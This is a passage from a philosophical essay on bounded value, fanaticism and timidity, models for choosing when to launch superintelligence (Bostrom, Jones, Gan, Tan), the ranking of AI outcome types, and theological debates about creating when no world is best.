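But it has trouble with two endless futures: Conservation, where almost everyone has a welfare of 2, and Depletion, where almost everyone has a welfare of 1. If both contain the same types of experience and brighten the same regions, each of those regions has infinite intensity in both futures. Without hyperreal numbers, the two futures tie, even though Conservation seems clearly better.

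A reader of Forethought's *The Saturation View*, a summary of the draft, raises a more serious problem. In an infinite universe, every type of experience may already have occurred infinitely often. Nothing anyone did, including murder, would then affect the value of the world. MacAskill concedes in the draft that we may live in such a universe. On the hyperreal version of the view, murder would make a difference, but only an infinitely small one, which any effect on the value of an unsaturated region would outweigh.

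### The St Petersburg gamble

A limit on value has its largest effect on choices under uncertainty. In the St Petersburg gamble, which Bernoulli described in 1738, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if heads comes up on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The chances of these prizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the expected value is infinite, like the expected duration of the future that might last 2, 4 or 8 centuries or more. As *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) points out, someone who maximises expected value should therefore pay any finite price to play, even though the chance of winning more than 100 is only 1 in 64. Total utilitarianism has the same implication if the prizes are numbers of happy lives.

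Bernoulli proposed that the value of a prize is its logarithm. In base 2, the prizes are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the gamble has an expected value of 2, the same as a guaranteed prize of 4. But the mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that larger prizes make the expected value infinite again. If the prizes are 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, their logarithms are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which double as fast as the probabilities halve. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) reports that Menger concluded that value must be bounded. On any scale without an upper bound, prizes can increase fast enough to make the expected value infinite.

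MacAskill needs a ceiling because it guarantees that the gamble always has a finite expected value. A logarithm also has diminishing returns, but it has no ceiling and doesn't guarantee this. If a prize of x is worth x/(x + 1), for example, value can't exceed 1, and the original gamble has an expected value of about 0.76, the same as a guaranteed prize of about 3.2.

*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) objects to requiring that value be bounded, and notes that the requirement is unnecessary if the possible prizes are themselves limited. Prizes may be limited in feasible futures, since a civilisation with finite resources could not provide ever larger ones. But a finite prize can still be so large that a tiny chance of it outweighs a guaranteed good outcome. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies people fill, a one-in-a-billion chance of filling 20 billion galaxies has the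 same expected value as a guarantee of filling 20, which is twice the value of a guarantee of filling ten.

Philosophers call the general problem fanaticism. A theory is fanatical if, for any guaranteed good outcome and any probability above zero, it ranks a gamble with that probability of winning a large enough prize, and otherwise nothing, above the guarantee. Bounded theories that rank gambles by expected value avoid this. If the guaranteed outcome has value V and the ceiling is M, any such gamble with less than a V/M chance of winning is worse than the guarantee.

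### Excessive caution

If a guaranteed outcome has 90% of the maximum value, no gamble with less than a 90% chance of success can be better. The closer a world is to the maximum, the less risk anyone should accept to improve it.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, illustrate the dilemma with a story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. He then offers a hundred years, with the probability again multiplied by 0.999, and so on. Each exchange seems worth making, but after 50,000 of them, the person's chance of living any longer is less than one in 10²¹.

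Suppose that x years are worth x/(x + 1).

| Years of life | Probability | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.9082 |
| 100 | 0.9980 | 0.9881 |
| 1,000 | 0.9970 | 0.9960 |
| 10,000 | 0.9960 | 0.9959 |

The person should stop at a thousand years. Even if the next offer were a trillion years instead of 10,000, its expected value would still be slightly below that of the thousand-year ticket.

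Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if it implies that sometimes no increase in a prize, however large, can make up for a tiny loss in the probability of winning it. They call a theory reckless if it implies that, for any guaranteed prize, an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough prize is better. They prove that every theory is timid or reckless, or else implies that "better than" is not transitive. If gambles are ranked by expected value, theories that put an upper limit on value are timid and theories that don't are reckless.

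To show why timidity is hard to accept, they describe a machine with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer could modify it to save 10,000 lives in 99% of the cases where it works, and 999 in the remaining 1%. That seems a clear improvement. The next change could raise the larger number to 100,000 and reduce the smaller one to 998, and so on. After a thousand such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A theory with a low enough ceiling ranks the final machine below the original, so on that theory at least one of the changes is not an improvement.

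Forethought argues that the Saturation View gives a reason to stop at some point. Once a future contains almost every worthwhile kind of experience in abundance, ten times as much welfare would mostly add near-duplicates. This argument is plausible for a gamble that would create more copies of existing minds. It is less convincing for the machine, because each person it could save would die if it failed, however many others had lived similar lives.

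### Dependence on distant lives

How close a world is to the ceiling depends on everyone in it, so people we cannot affect can change which of our options is better. Suppose we use tanh and can either create one trillion happy people for certain or take an 80% chance of creating two trillion. If the universe is otherwise empty, the gamble is better, with an expected value of 0.771 against 0.762. If five trillion happy people already live in a distant galaxy, the guarantee is better, because it leaves the world 0.000012 short of the ceiling, while the gamble leaves it 0.000019 short on average.

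The Saturation View limits this dependence. If two populations brighten separate parts of the map, the value of both together is the sum of their separate values. Ancient Egyptians or aliens would matter to our choices only if their experiences were similar to those we could create. MacAskill also suggests that each experience brightens only a tiny part of the map, and that brightness stays nearly proportional to intensity until there are enormous numbers of near-duplicates. If so, the view would give the same answer as total utilitarianism in most ordinary decisions.

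Tobias Häberli replies in the discussion of MacAskill's post that a deep and happy life would still add almost no value to the world if enough similar lives existed elsewhere. We also can't find out whether such lives exist. He thinks it is fair to raise these cases because the repugnant conclusion, which MacAskill uses against total utilitarianism, also depends on enormous populations.

MacAskill accepts this dependence on what else has existed as part of valuing variety. If trillions of exact replicas of an ancient Egyptian society had already existed, he thinks it would be reasonable to prefer creating something new. This preference is plausible when we are choosing which lives to create, but less so when we are deciding whether to help someone who already exists.

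### Suffering near saturation

If bad experiences saturate too, adding more suffering to a world that already has a lot of it does little harm. Suppose the grid already contains 6,000 units of suffering of a type in the middle of one side. Each of the six cells it reaches has a negative intensity of 1,000, so any further suffering of this type can reduce the world's value by only about 0.006. If there are no good experiences yet, one barely good experience with a welfare of 0.007 adds slightly more than this maximum loss, so creating it together with any amount of this suffering would improve the world.

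MacAskill calls this the cheap suffering problem. He considers his view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. He could let suffering add up without limit, but fanaticism would then return. An arbitrarily small chance of enough suffering would outweigh a near-certainty of bliss.

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that badness has no limit, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. It adds that if goodness does have a limit, common-sense utopia would be close to it, whereas people could fill about 10²² star systems with suffering. Even a very small chance of that outcome could then make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

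Forethought replies that any theory with a lower limit on value has a similar problem of giving too little weight to added suffering if it ranks gambles by expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to already contain an enormous amount of suffering. One action would create a barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it is not. With a lower limit, the action is better than doing nothing if there is already enough suffering in the second case. MacAskill would make such cases rarer by setting the lower limit so low that it matters only with astronomical numbers of near-duplicates, but the theory would still have this implication.

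Some critics also doubt that a variety of tortures is worse than the same amount of one torture. MacAskill is unsure himself and suggests that all bad experiences could count as a single type. Variety would then make no difference to how bad a world is, but the badness of suffering could still saturate.

### Who draws the map

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects the whole method. It argues that the formula will deliver the results the theorist wants, because the theorist decides which experiences are similar and how much each region can contribute. The institute, which trains and funds people who build AI, agrees that a varied future is better than one full of copies, but it follows John Stuart Mill in valuing variety because people discover what makes a life good by trying different ways of living. It also borrows Karl Popper's argument that nobody can know today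 what people will learn only tomorrow, and concludes that a theorist cannot work out in advance which future is best.

MacAskill's draft, which predates this criticism, openly describes the map and its distances as "mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want". He defends choosing them on this basis by appeal to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they agree. Philosophers test every theory of value partly in this way, including total utilitarianism, so the charge does not count against his theory more than against others.

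How value is divided among kinds of experience does matter for anyone who wants to use the formula to find the best future. Suppose one planner assigns 90% of the available value to human-like experiences and 10% to alien ones, while another does the reverse. Under the same formula, a future that saturates only the human-like region is worth about 90% of the maximum to the first planner and 10% to the second, so they would disagree about whether it is better than a future that saturates only the alien region. The draft does not specify a map that could settle their disagreement, and the alien region would include experiences that nobody has yet had.

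## Ranking launch dates and types of outcome

The Saturation View requires a map of every worthwhile kind of experience, and nobody has one. People who plan for AI usually compare something simpler than whole futures. Some describe the future by one quantity, such as the date someone launches superintelligence, and look for the best value of that quantity. Others sort futures into a few types, such as "AI takes over" or "nobody builds superintelligence", and rank the types.

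Either way, each item in the ranking covers many futures, some wonderful and some terrible, so its rank depends on how likely each future is.

### An invented launch model

Suppose that launching superintelligence today has a 20% risk of killing everyone. Safety research multiplies this risk by e^(−0.1t) after t years, which lowers it by nearly 10% a year. Meanwhile, 1% of the people alive today die each year. All these numbers are invented. The expected share of today's people who are alive just after a launch in year t is

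S(t) = e^(−0.01t) × (1 − 0.2e^(−0.1t))

The first factor is the share of people still alive at the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch does not kill them.

| Years until launch | Risk at launch | Expected share of today's people alive after launch | Chance that humanity survives the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 13.4% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 7.9 | 9.1% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
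| 20 | 2.7% | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.61 | 0.999 |

The expected share peaks at about 7.9 years, when the chance of a safe launch is growing by 1% of its value each year, just enough to offset the 1% of people who die annually. Waiting longer loses more lives than it saves.

If only the survival of humanity counts, the deaths of today's people make no difference as long as others replace them. The later the launch, the closer the chance of surviving it gets to 1, but it never reaches 1. On this view, every launch date is worse than a later one, so none is best. The theorem about compact sets does not apply because the set of dates has no end.

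Nothing else threatens humanity in this version of the model, so never launching would be the best option if the planner may choose it. If other dangers instead have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and a successful launch would end them, there is again a best date, about 30 years away. With the same safety research, the best date can therefore be 8 years away, 30 years away or nonexistent, depending on who counts and what other dangers exist.

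### Bostrom's model

Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* applies the same trade-off to years of life. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation. A better surgeon may become available later, but the patient may die first.

The paper counts only people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. Bostrom also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, digital minds with moral status and infinite ethics.

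He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch, new medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. After a failed launch, everyone dies at once. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching now gives people more years on average whenever the risk x satisfies

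(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true of any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

The choice of a date is more complicated, because safety research lowers the risk while people go on dying. Let p₀ be the risk today and r the rate at which it falls. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The expected number of years left for someone alive today is

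E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term covers the years before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. E(t) is highest at

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year.

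| Years until launch | Risk at launch | Share of today's people who live to see it | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| 9.4 | 18.6% | 79% | 910 |
| 30 | 2.1% | 47% | 668 |

Waiting 30 years makes the launch far safer but is worse than launching today, because more than half of the people who could have benefited die before the launch.

At this rate of progress, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. That takes 13.8 years if the risk starts at 80% and about eight months if it starts at 20%. The remaining wait gets shorter as the risk falls, so a planner who was told to wait three years would be told a year later to wait two. A reader of the paper's online version had worried that the planner would get the same advice each year and so would never launch.

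The best delay is longest when safety progress is fairly slow. If the risk starts at 50%, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a delay of 1.7 years when the risk falls by 90% a year, 3.9 years when it falls by 50%, and 9.4 years when it falls by 10%. When it falls by only 1% a year, launching at once is best, because waiting reduces the risk too little.

### Discounting, quality of life and caution

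Bostrom then changes how much the years of life are worth, first by discounting them by 3% a year. At this rate, 40 expected years are worth about 18, and 1,400 are worth about 33. If waiting brought no extra safety, launching would be worthwhile only at risks below about 44%, instead of 97%.

Next, he assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. That favours an earlier launch, but only up to a point. If the risk falls by 10% a year and the discount rate is 3%, launching at once is never best when the risk is above about 34%, however good life would be afterwards. When life afterwards would be extremely good, the chance of living to enjoy it matters most, and a short wait improves that chance.

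Finally, Bostrom accounts for risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even with a small bonus for accepting. He therefore raises the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, so that each extra year adds less than the one before. The exponent comes from studies of how people value length of life.

The columns of the next table add these changes one at a time.

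| Risk today and its yearly fall | Basic model | With 3% discounting | With life twice as good after launch | With caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling by 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | At once | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling by 1% | At once | 29.1 years | At once | 4.4 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, falling by 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
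| 80%, falling by 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

Bostrom concludes that long delays are best only when the risk is very high and safety research makes slow but useful progress. The table supports this general pattern but gives less support for any particular date. When research halves the risk each year, the best delay is between three and four years at every setting. When research lowers the risk by 1% a year, changing the discount rate alone can move the best date by decades, and no experiment can determine which discount rate is right.

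Using an average lifespan also hides conflicts of interest. Under the basic formula, with a risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left should want a launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so giving extra weight to those who are worse off would bring the best date forward. Recommending one date for everybody therefore involves a choice about how to weigh these people's interests against each other.

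### Moving fast and then pausing

A constant rate of safety progress is a simplification. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the finished system, they can test it directly and perhaps use it to help with the research. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* therefore separates the time until AGI exists from any pause before its release.

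In one scenario, AGI is five years away. The risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, to about 30% when AGI arrives. It then falls at 70% a year for 0.3 years, to about 21%, and at 25% a year for the next year, to about 15%. Progress then slows to 10% a year for five years, and to 2% a year after that. With the discounting, quality of life and caution described above, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends.

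The planner might also be able to speed up the arrival of AGI. If the risk starts at 20% in the same scenario and AGI arrives after the full five years, the best launch date is about 5.3 years from now. If the planner could have AGI immediately, the best date would be 1.3 years from now, and the planner would spend all of that time on a pause. Safety improves faster once the finished system exists, so it helps to reach that stage early.

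Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on a burst of safety progress after AGI arrives, and the speed and length of that burst are assumptions rather than measurements. It also depends on someone being able and willing to pause at that point, when the pressure to release the system may be strongest.

Better medicine would favour a longer pause, because fewer people would die during it. If death rates fell to the level of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as AGI existed but before its release, the best pause in the scenario with a 50% starting risk would be 6.1 years instead of 1.3. Bostrom thinks any sudden change in death rates around that time would more likely be an increase, because systems close to AGI could help people make weapons or destabilise politics.

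He also considers a planner who doesn't know how risky the finished system is. The initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%, and the chance that it fails a test equals its risk at that moment. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. The planner should lower this estimate to about 24% if the system passes and raise it to about 64% if it fails. The planner should therefore not fix a date in advance, because a rule that bases the launch decision on the test results so far can do better than any single date.

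However, nobody can simply set the date or the rule. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might refuse to pause later, when it would help more. It could also push development into secret military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He worries less about a leading company pausing while it is ahead, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. For these reasons, he says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

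### Planners with other aims

Bostrom's planner adds up the years that existing people can expect to live. Other models use the same kind of trade-off with different aims.

In his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones models a utilitarian planner who chooses how many years to use AI. In the model, AI speeds up economic growth, but each year of use carries the same risk of extinction. According to the summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best number of years depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner should accept a much larger total risk.

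An invented example shows why the value of extra income matters so much. Suppose well-being is 5 today, AI raises income by 8% a year, and each year of using AI has a 1% risk of extinction. The planner wants to maximise the chance of survival multiplied by well-being when AI use stops.

| How well-being grows over t years | Best time to stop | Total risk by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 0.08t, which has no limit | 37.5 years | 31% |
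| 6 − e^(−0.08t), which never exceeds 6 | 5.1 years | 5% |

Well-being starts at the same level and rises at the same initial speed in both cases. In the second case, people are soon so close to the limit of well-being that more income is not worth the danger. Theories that put a ceiling on value imply the same caution.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of releasing superintelligence against the other dangers it could protect us from, such as biological weapons. The best time to release it is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe release equals the yearly risk from those other dangers. This is the same condition as in the invented launch model, with extinction in place of individual deaths. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people concerned with their own survival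 should accept even more risk, so making AI safer might only encourage them to release it sooner.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can keep two promises instead of maximising one total. The first is a ceiling on the monthly risk that people permanently lose control of AI. The second is that AI will reach each level of capability at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, so that a rival can't take the lead. Nobody knows how much a month of research improves safety, so the regulator has to keep both promises at every rate of safety progress it cannot rule out.

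In Gan's scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months, so the second promise allows 30 months. To meet the ceiling, safety research must make the final system about 57 times less dangerous than it would otherwise be. At the assumed rate of progress, this takes at least 17.2 months, even if the company uses all its computing power for safety. If research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

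Gan proposes working only on safety at first and then following the full-speed path. Computing power doubles every six months, so a company that starts the path a year late has four times as much. It can then follow the path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend much of the rest on safety. One such policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe even at the lowest research productivity at which both promises hold. The risk at full speed is 75%, according to the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not based on data. Under the policy, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

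Gan reports the risk and the value of services separately and does not convert one into the other, so the model has no single best policy. Full speed is better for customers and the slower policy is safer, so neither is better on both measures, as with Garden and Academy. Most people would probably give up 13% of the services to avoid 67 percentage points of risk. But they might disagree about whether to give up another 5% to lower the risk from 8% to 7%, and the model doesn't specify how much a reduction in risk is worth in lost services.

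Competitors may also be unable to wait until the date a planner would choose. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to release AGI and proves that they always release it earlier than a planner acting for both would. Suppose each can release it today with a 20% risk of a disaster in which each player loses 100, and being first is worth 10. If the other player is going to release it anyway, going first is worth 10 − 20 = −10 and going second is worth −20. Going first is better by 10 no matter how much each player would lose in a disaster. A planner who adds up both players' interests gets 10 − 40 = −30 from a release and 0 from waiting, so the planner waits.

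The size of the disaster doesn't affect the players' decision to rush, because each expects it to be equally likely whoever goes first. Its size would matter if a more careful player could make the release safer or persuade the other to wait. Tan suggests making players pay for the harm they risk causing to others, or having the winner share the prize. If the winner gave half of the 10 to the other player, both would get −15 whoever went first, and neither would have a reason to rush.

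### The objection that future people count too

Bostrom's critics have focused on his decision to count only people who exist now. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom finds this especially surprising because Bostrom's earlier work helped establish the view that it matters greatly what happens to the enormous number of people who could live in the far future. Haggstrom calls the restriction a kind of "deniability clause" because, if anyone objects to a reckless recommendation, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

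Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. Many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths, and Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand years of life. Bostrom also doesn't ask for anybody's consent. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence.

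A planner could answer the objection about future people by adding them to the total, but the objection about consent would remain. If people have a right to refuse the gamble, launching on the best date without their agreement would still be wrong, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even if the operation would lengthen the patient's life.

Readers raised similar points in the discussion below the paper's online version. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He said it might be one part of a more plausible view, and he thinks it useful to work out what each part implies before combining them. He added that his earlier papers had done the same for the view that counts all possible people equally, which is even further from how governments make decisions. Governments spend much more on current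 citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now.

One critic answered that giving future people less weight is very different from giving them none. Most politicians would consider it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if all the people now alive lived happily. The critic also complained that the paper often omits the qualification from its conclusions, such as the claim that surgery is a better comparison for superintelligence than Russian roulette.

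The early launch dates result mostly from Bostrom's decision to study only one consideration. He is right that a philosopher may do this, and he states the restriction in both the paper's title and its introduction. Another reader tested its effect by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, they could then wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4. Their life expectancy would be about 819 years instead of 910, and the risk at launch would be 6.3% instead of 18.6%. People who care only slightly about the future of humanity could therefore reasonably want to wait twice as long.

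Another objection concerns how the model treats risk. Suppose one launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and another is certain to kill a randomly chosen half of the population. If the survivors live equally long in both cases, everyone's life expectancy is the same, so the basic model ranks the launches equally. But the second would be an atrocity, and the first seems even worse to anyone who wants humanity to survive, because the second leaves survivors who could have descendants.

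Bostrom replied that the simple comparison between launching now and never launching was meant to show only which risks increase life expectancy, not which are acceptable. He also suggested that killing some people on purpose may be wrong in a way that allowing a risky technology is not, and that some people care about inequality between those who die and those who live. These are good reasons to treat the two launches differently, and also to think that life expectancy leaves out something important.

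The model also assumes that the worst a failed launch can do is kill people. Some readers thought that people might instead end up in permanent servitude to an AI or to whoever controls it. If failure would be as bad as success would be good, the effect on the formula is the same as doubling the risk. With a risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay then rises from 9.4 years to about 16.

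### Ranking types of future

A launch date gives us very little information about what happens afterward. Types of outcome are more informative because they can include who controls the AI and what happens to everyone else. *Ranking the endgames of AI development*, a post on an online forum, divides the possibilities for the next century or two into twelve types using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a major catastrophe, whether anyone builds superintelligence and whether AI takes over.

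The author ranks the types mainly by the quality of the average person's life. The best is a superintelligence that follows the values of society as a whole and respects other conscious beings. Next come a world in which many groups control superintelligences and a world in which nobody builds one. A superintelligence that benefits only humans comes fourth, and one that serves only its creators comes fifth. Further down are an AI takeover that turns out well for people, an AI tyranny, a major catastrophe and the death of nearly everyone. The last two types are worlds so full of suffering that the people in them would rather be dead.

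The list is useful because it includes outcomes between utopia and extinction. But the author concedes that the types overlap in moral value, and their definitions allow the overlap to be large. In a "major catastrophe", civilisation has still not regained today's technology after 100 years, but it might do so after 150 and then flourish for a million years. In "everyone dies", the population falls by more than 99.9%, which could still leave nearly eight million survivors out of eight billion. The author expects their numbers to keep falling in most such worlds, but in some they might recover.

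When types overlap like this, we can't rank them just by looking at what they contain. The next table gives invented values for three versions of each of two types.

| Type | Bad version | Middling version | Good version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligence | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Superintelligence serves only its creators | 5 | 40 | 95 |

The second type can be better than anything in the first if the creators are generous, and worse than all of it if they are despots. So neither type is sure to be at least as good as the other, since that would require one type's worst version to be at least as good as the other's best.

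A planner can still rank them by expected value, but this requires a probability for each version. Suppose the three versions of the first type have probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, giving it an expected value of 48. Someone who distrusts AI companies might give the versions of the second type probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, for an expected value of 24.5. Someone who trusts the companies might reverse those probabilities and get 69.5. The two people could agree about how good each future would be and still rank the types in opposite orders.

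The probabilities can also depend on how a type comes about. If countries freely agree not to build superintelligence, the good version of the first type might have a probability of 80% and the bad version 20%, for an expected value of 60. If a global dictatorship enforces the ban, these probabilities might be reversed, for an expected value of 30. If the three versions of the second type are equally likely, its expected value is about 47. A world without superintelligence is then better than the second type if countries agree to it but worse if a dictatorship imposes it, so no fixed ranking of the two types could guide both decisions.

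A planner could divide the types further, for example by separating an agreed ban from an enforced one. This reduces the overlap, but each new type still contains many futures. The overlap would disappear if the planner defined the types by value, with every future above 50 in one type and the rest in another. Bostrom's Maxipok rule makes a rough division of this kind between OK outcomes and existential catastrophes. But to sort futures this way, the planner must already know roughly how good each one is, which types such as "nobody builds superintelligence" were supposed to make unnecessary.

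## How to choose when no future is best

Some critics of Leibniz argue that for every possible world, there is a better one. If they are right, God could not have created the best world, and philosophers of religion disagree about whether he could still be perfectly good. Their debate also matters for people, who may have to choose among futures when none is the best.

### Rowe's principle

Rowe (2002), in *Can God be Free?*, argues that no perfectly good being could create a world if it could always create a better one. His principle is that if an all-knowing being creates a world when it could have created a better one, there could be a morally better being. But nothing could be morally better than a perfectly good being, so the creator would not be perfectly good. Creating nothing would not help, because some worlds are better than one in which God exists alone. Rowe concludes that if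 no world is unsurpassable, the God of traditional theism does not exist.

In *Divine Unsurpassability*, Kraay (2007) splits the reasoning into two steps. The first is that if what an agent produces could have been better, then, other things being equal, the agent's action could have been better. The second is that if the action could have been better, so could the agent. The most natural reply is to deny one of these steps.

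Thomas Morris and Norman Kretzmann object that if there is no best world, creating it is impossible, and God can't be at fault for failing to do the impossible. Rowe agrees, but objects that God could always have created a better world than the one he did. He imagines a creator who looks over an endless series of good worlds and picks the first, which contains only one moment of pleasure in some lower animal. The lack of a best world would be a poor excuse for that choice.

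The example shows only that some choices are bad even when none is best. The creator of the first world gave up an enormous amount of good and gained nothing in return. Someone who created the millionth world also gave up some good, but would have done so whatever they chose.

### Jove, Juno and Thor

Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder (1994), in *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World*, deny that a creator who makes a better world must be a better agent. They imagine Jove, an all-powerful, all-knowing and good being. He rules out unacceptable worlds, such as those in which some people's lives are not worth living, and numbers the rest from the worst upwards. He then builds a device that picks a number at random. It picks 777, and he creates that world. Another creator, Juno, uses an identical device and gets world 999. Juno has done more good, but only by luck, so she is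 no better than Jove. Similarly, Mother Teresa would not have been a worse person if she had been assassinated in 1990 and so had helped fewer people.

A third creator, Thor, picks world 888 without a device because it is better than 777. The Howard-Snyders reply that Jove could have reasoned the same way, but he would then have noticed that 999 is better than 888, and so on. Someone who rejects every world that has a better one ends up creating nothing, which is worse than creating world 777.

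Rowe answers that Thor has a higher standard, because he rejects some worlds that Jove would accept. In *The Real Problem of No Best World* (1996), the Howard-Snyders ask what reason Thor could have for his standard. If he rejects a world because a better one is available, the same reason rules out every world. If he has no reason, his choice is as arbitrary as Jove's.

Rowe replies in a later paper that Jove and Thor can follow the same rule, which is to reject any world they consider unacceptable if they can create a better one. They disagree only about what is acceptable, since Thor rejects the first 800 worlds and Jove rejects none. Rowe compares this to his own rule of never buying Jonathan apples when the shop has Gala apples, which taste better. He also thinks there could be an endless series of creators with ever higher standards, in which case none of them would be perfectly good.

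The apple rule is easier to follow because the shop runs out of better apples. Rejecting 801 worlds instead of 800 would not obviously make Thor morally better. But the Howard-Snyders have a similar difficulty. If no single step up in standards matters, a creator who would settle for the first world is as good as one who would insist on at least the millionth, and Rowe's example makes that hard to believe.

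In *Rival creator arguments and the best of all possible worlds*, Grover (2004) doubts that Jove could use a random device, because an all-knowing and all-powerful being would know the result in advance and could control it. The Howard-Snyders anticipate this and say that Jove could instead have picked world 777 arbitrarily. Grover accepts that we should not think less of someone because of facts beyond their control, and nobody controls whether there is a best world. He is still troubled that a weaker creator might have done more good. A being that could create only world 1,000 would have produced a better world than Jove did. Believers would then have to admit that the world might have been better if God had not existed.

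### Adams on grace

Adams argues that even if there is a best world, a perfectly good God could create a worse one. Suppose the people in the worse world would not exist in the best one, their lives are worth living, and none of them could be happier in any other world. Then God has not wronged them by creating that world. He has not wronged the people of the best world either, because they never exist, and Adams thinks merely possible people have no rights.

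The choice might still show a flaw in God's character. Adams replies that the choice could come from grace, which he defines as a disposition to love people whether or not they deserve it. A gracious creator does not worry whether he could have loved someone more excellent.

Rowe objects that this shows at most that God has no duty to create the best world, and a perfect being might do more than its duty. Erik Wielenberg argues that such a God would have grace but lack another virtue, the disposition to pursue things in proportion to their value.

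Adams does not extend the argument to every human choice. He thinks it is not wrong to breed goldfish instead of more intelligent animals. But he thinks it would be wrong for a couple to take a drug in order to conceive a child with a severe intellectual disability, even if the child was happy and would not otherwise have existed, because parents must respect God's purposes for human life. A planner who does not rely on that reason needs another explanation for why it can be wrong to choose a worse future in which nobody has a complaint. In most real decisions, though, some people do have a complaint, because they already exist and would have been better off under a different policy.

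### Settling for less

*Is motivated submaximization good enough for God?* (Kraay, 2021) examines two ways of defending a choice of less than the best. Someone who satisfices aims only for a certain amount of good and accepts an option that provides it. The philosopher Chris Tucker contrasts this with "motivated submaximization", in which someone aims for as much good as possible but accepts less because of another consideration. For example, a parent may leave money to their children even though it would do more good elsewhere.

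Tucker suggests that the absence of a best option could be such a consideration. If a genie offers you any level of well-being, with no upper limit, it seems reasonable to name a very high level, even though you could have named a higher one. But Kraay notes that some philosophers, including Rubio, think no choice is permissible in such cases.

Even if the choice is permissible for a human, Kraay doubts that this is enough for God, who is supposed to be unsurpassably good and rational. Assuming that God may do what humans may do already assumes that Rowe is wrong. Special relationships do not seem to justify God's choice either, because before creation there is nobody for him to have a relationship with. He would be equally responsible for the existence of anyone he created, and theists usually hold that he would love everyone equally.

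These doubts do not apply to people. Nobody expects a planner to be unsurpassable, and planners have families and fellow citizens. However, a planner, like God, cannot avoid choosing. Someone can refuse the genie's offer, but if God creates nothing, he has still chosen a world. A government that does nothing about AI likewise allows some future to happen, and that future may be among the worst.

### The Devil's offer to Susan

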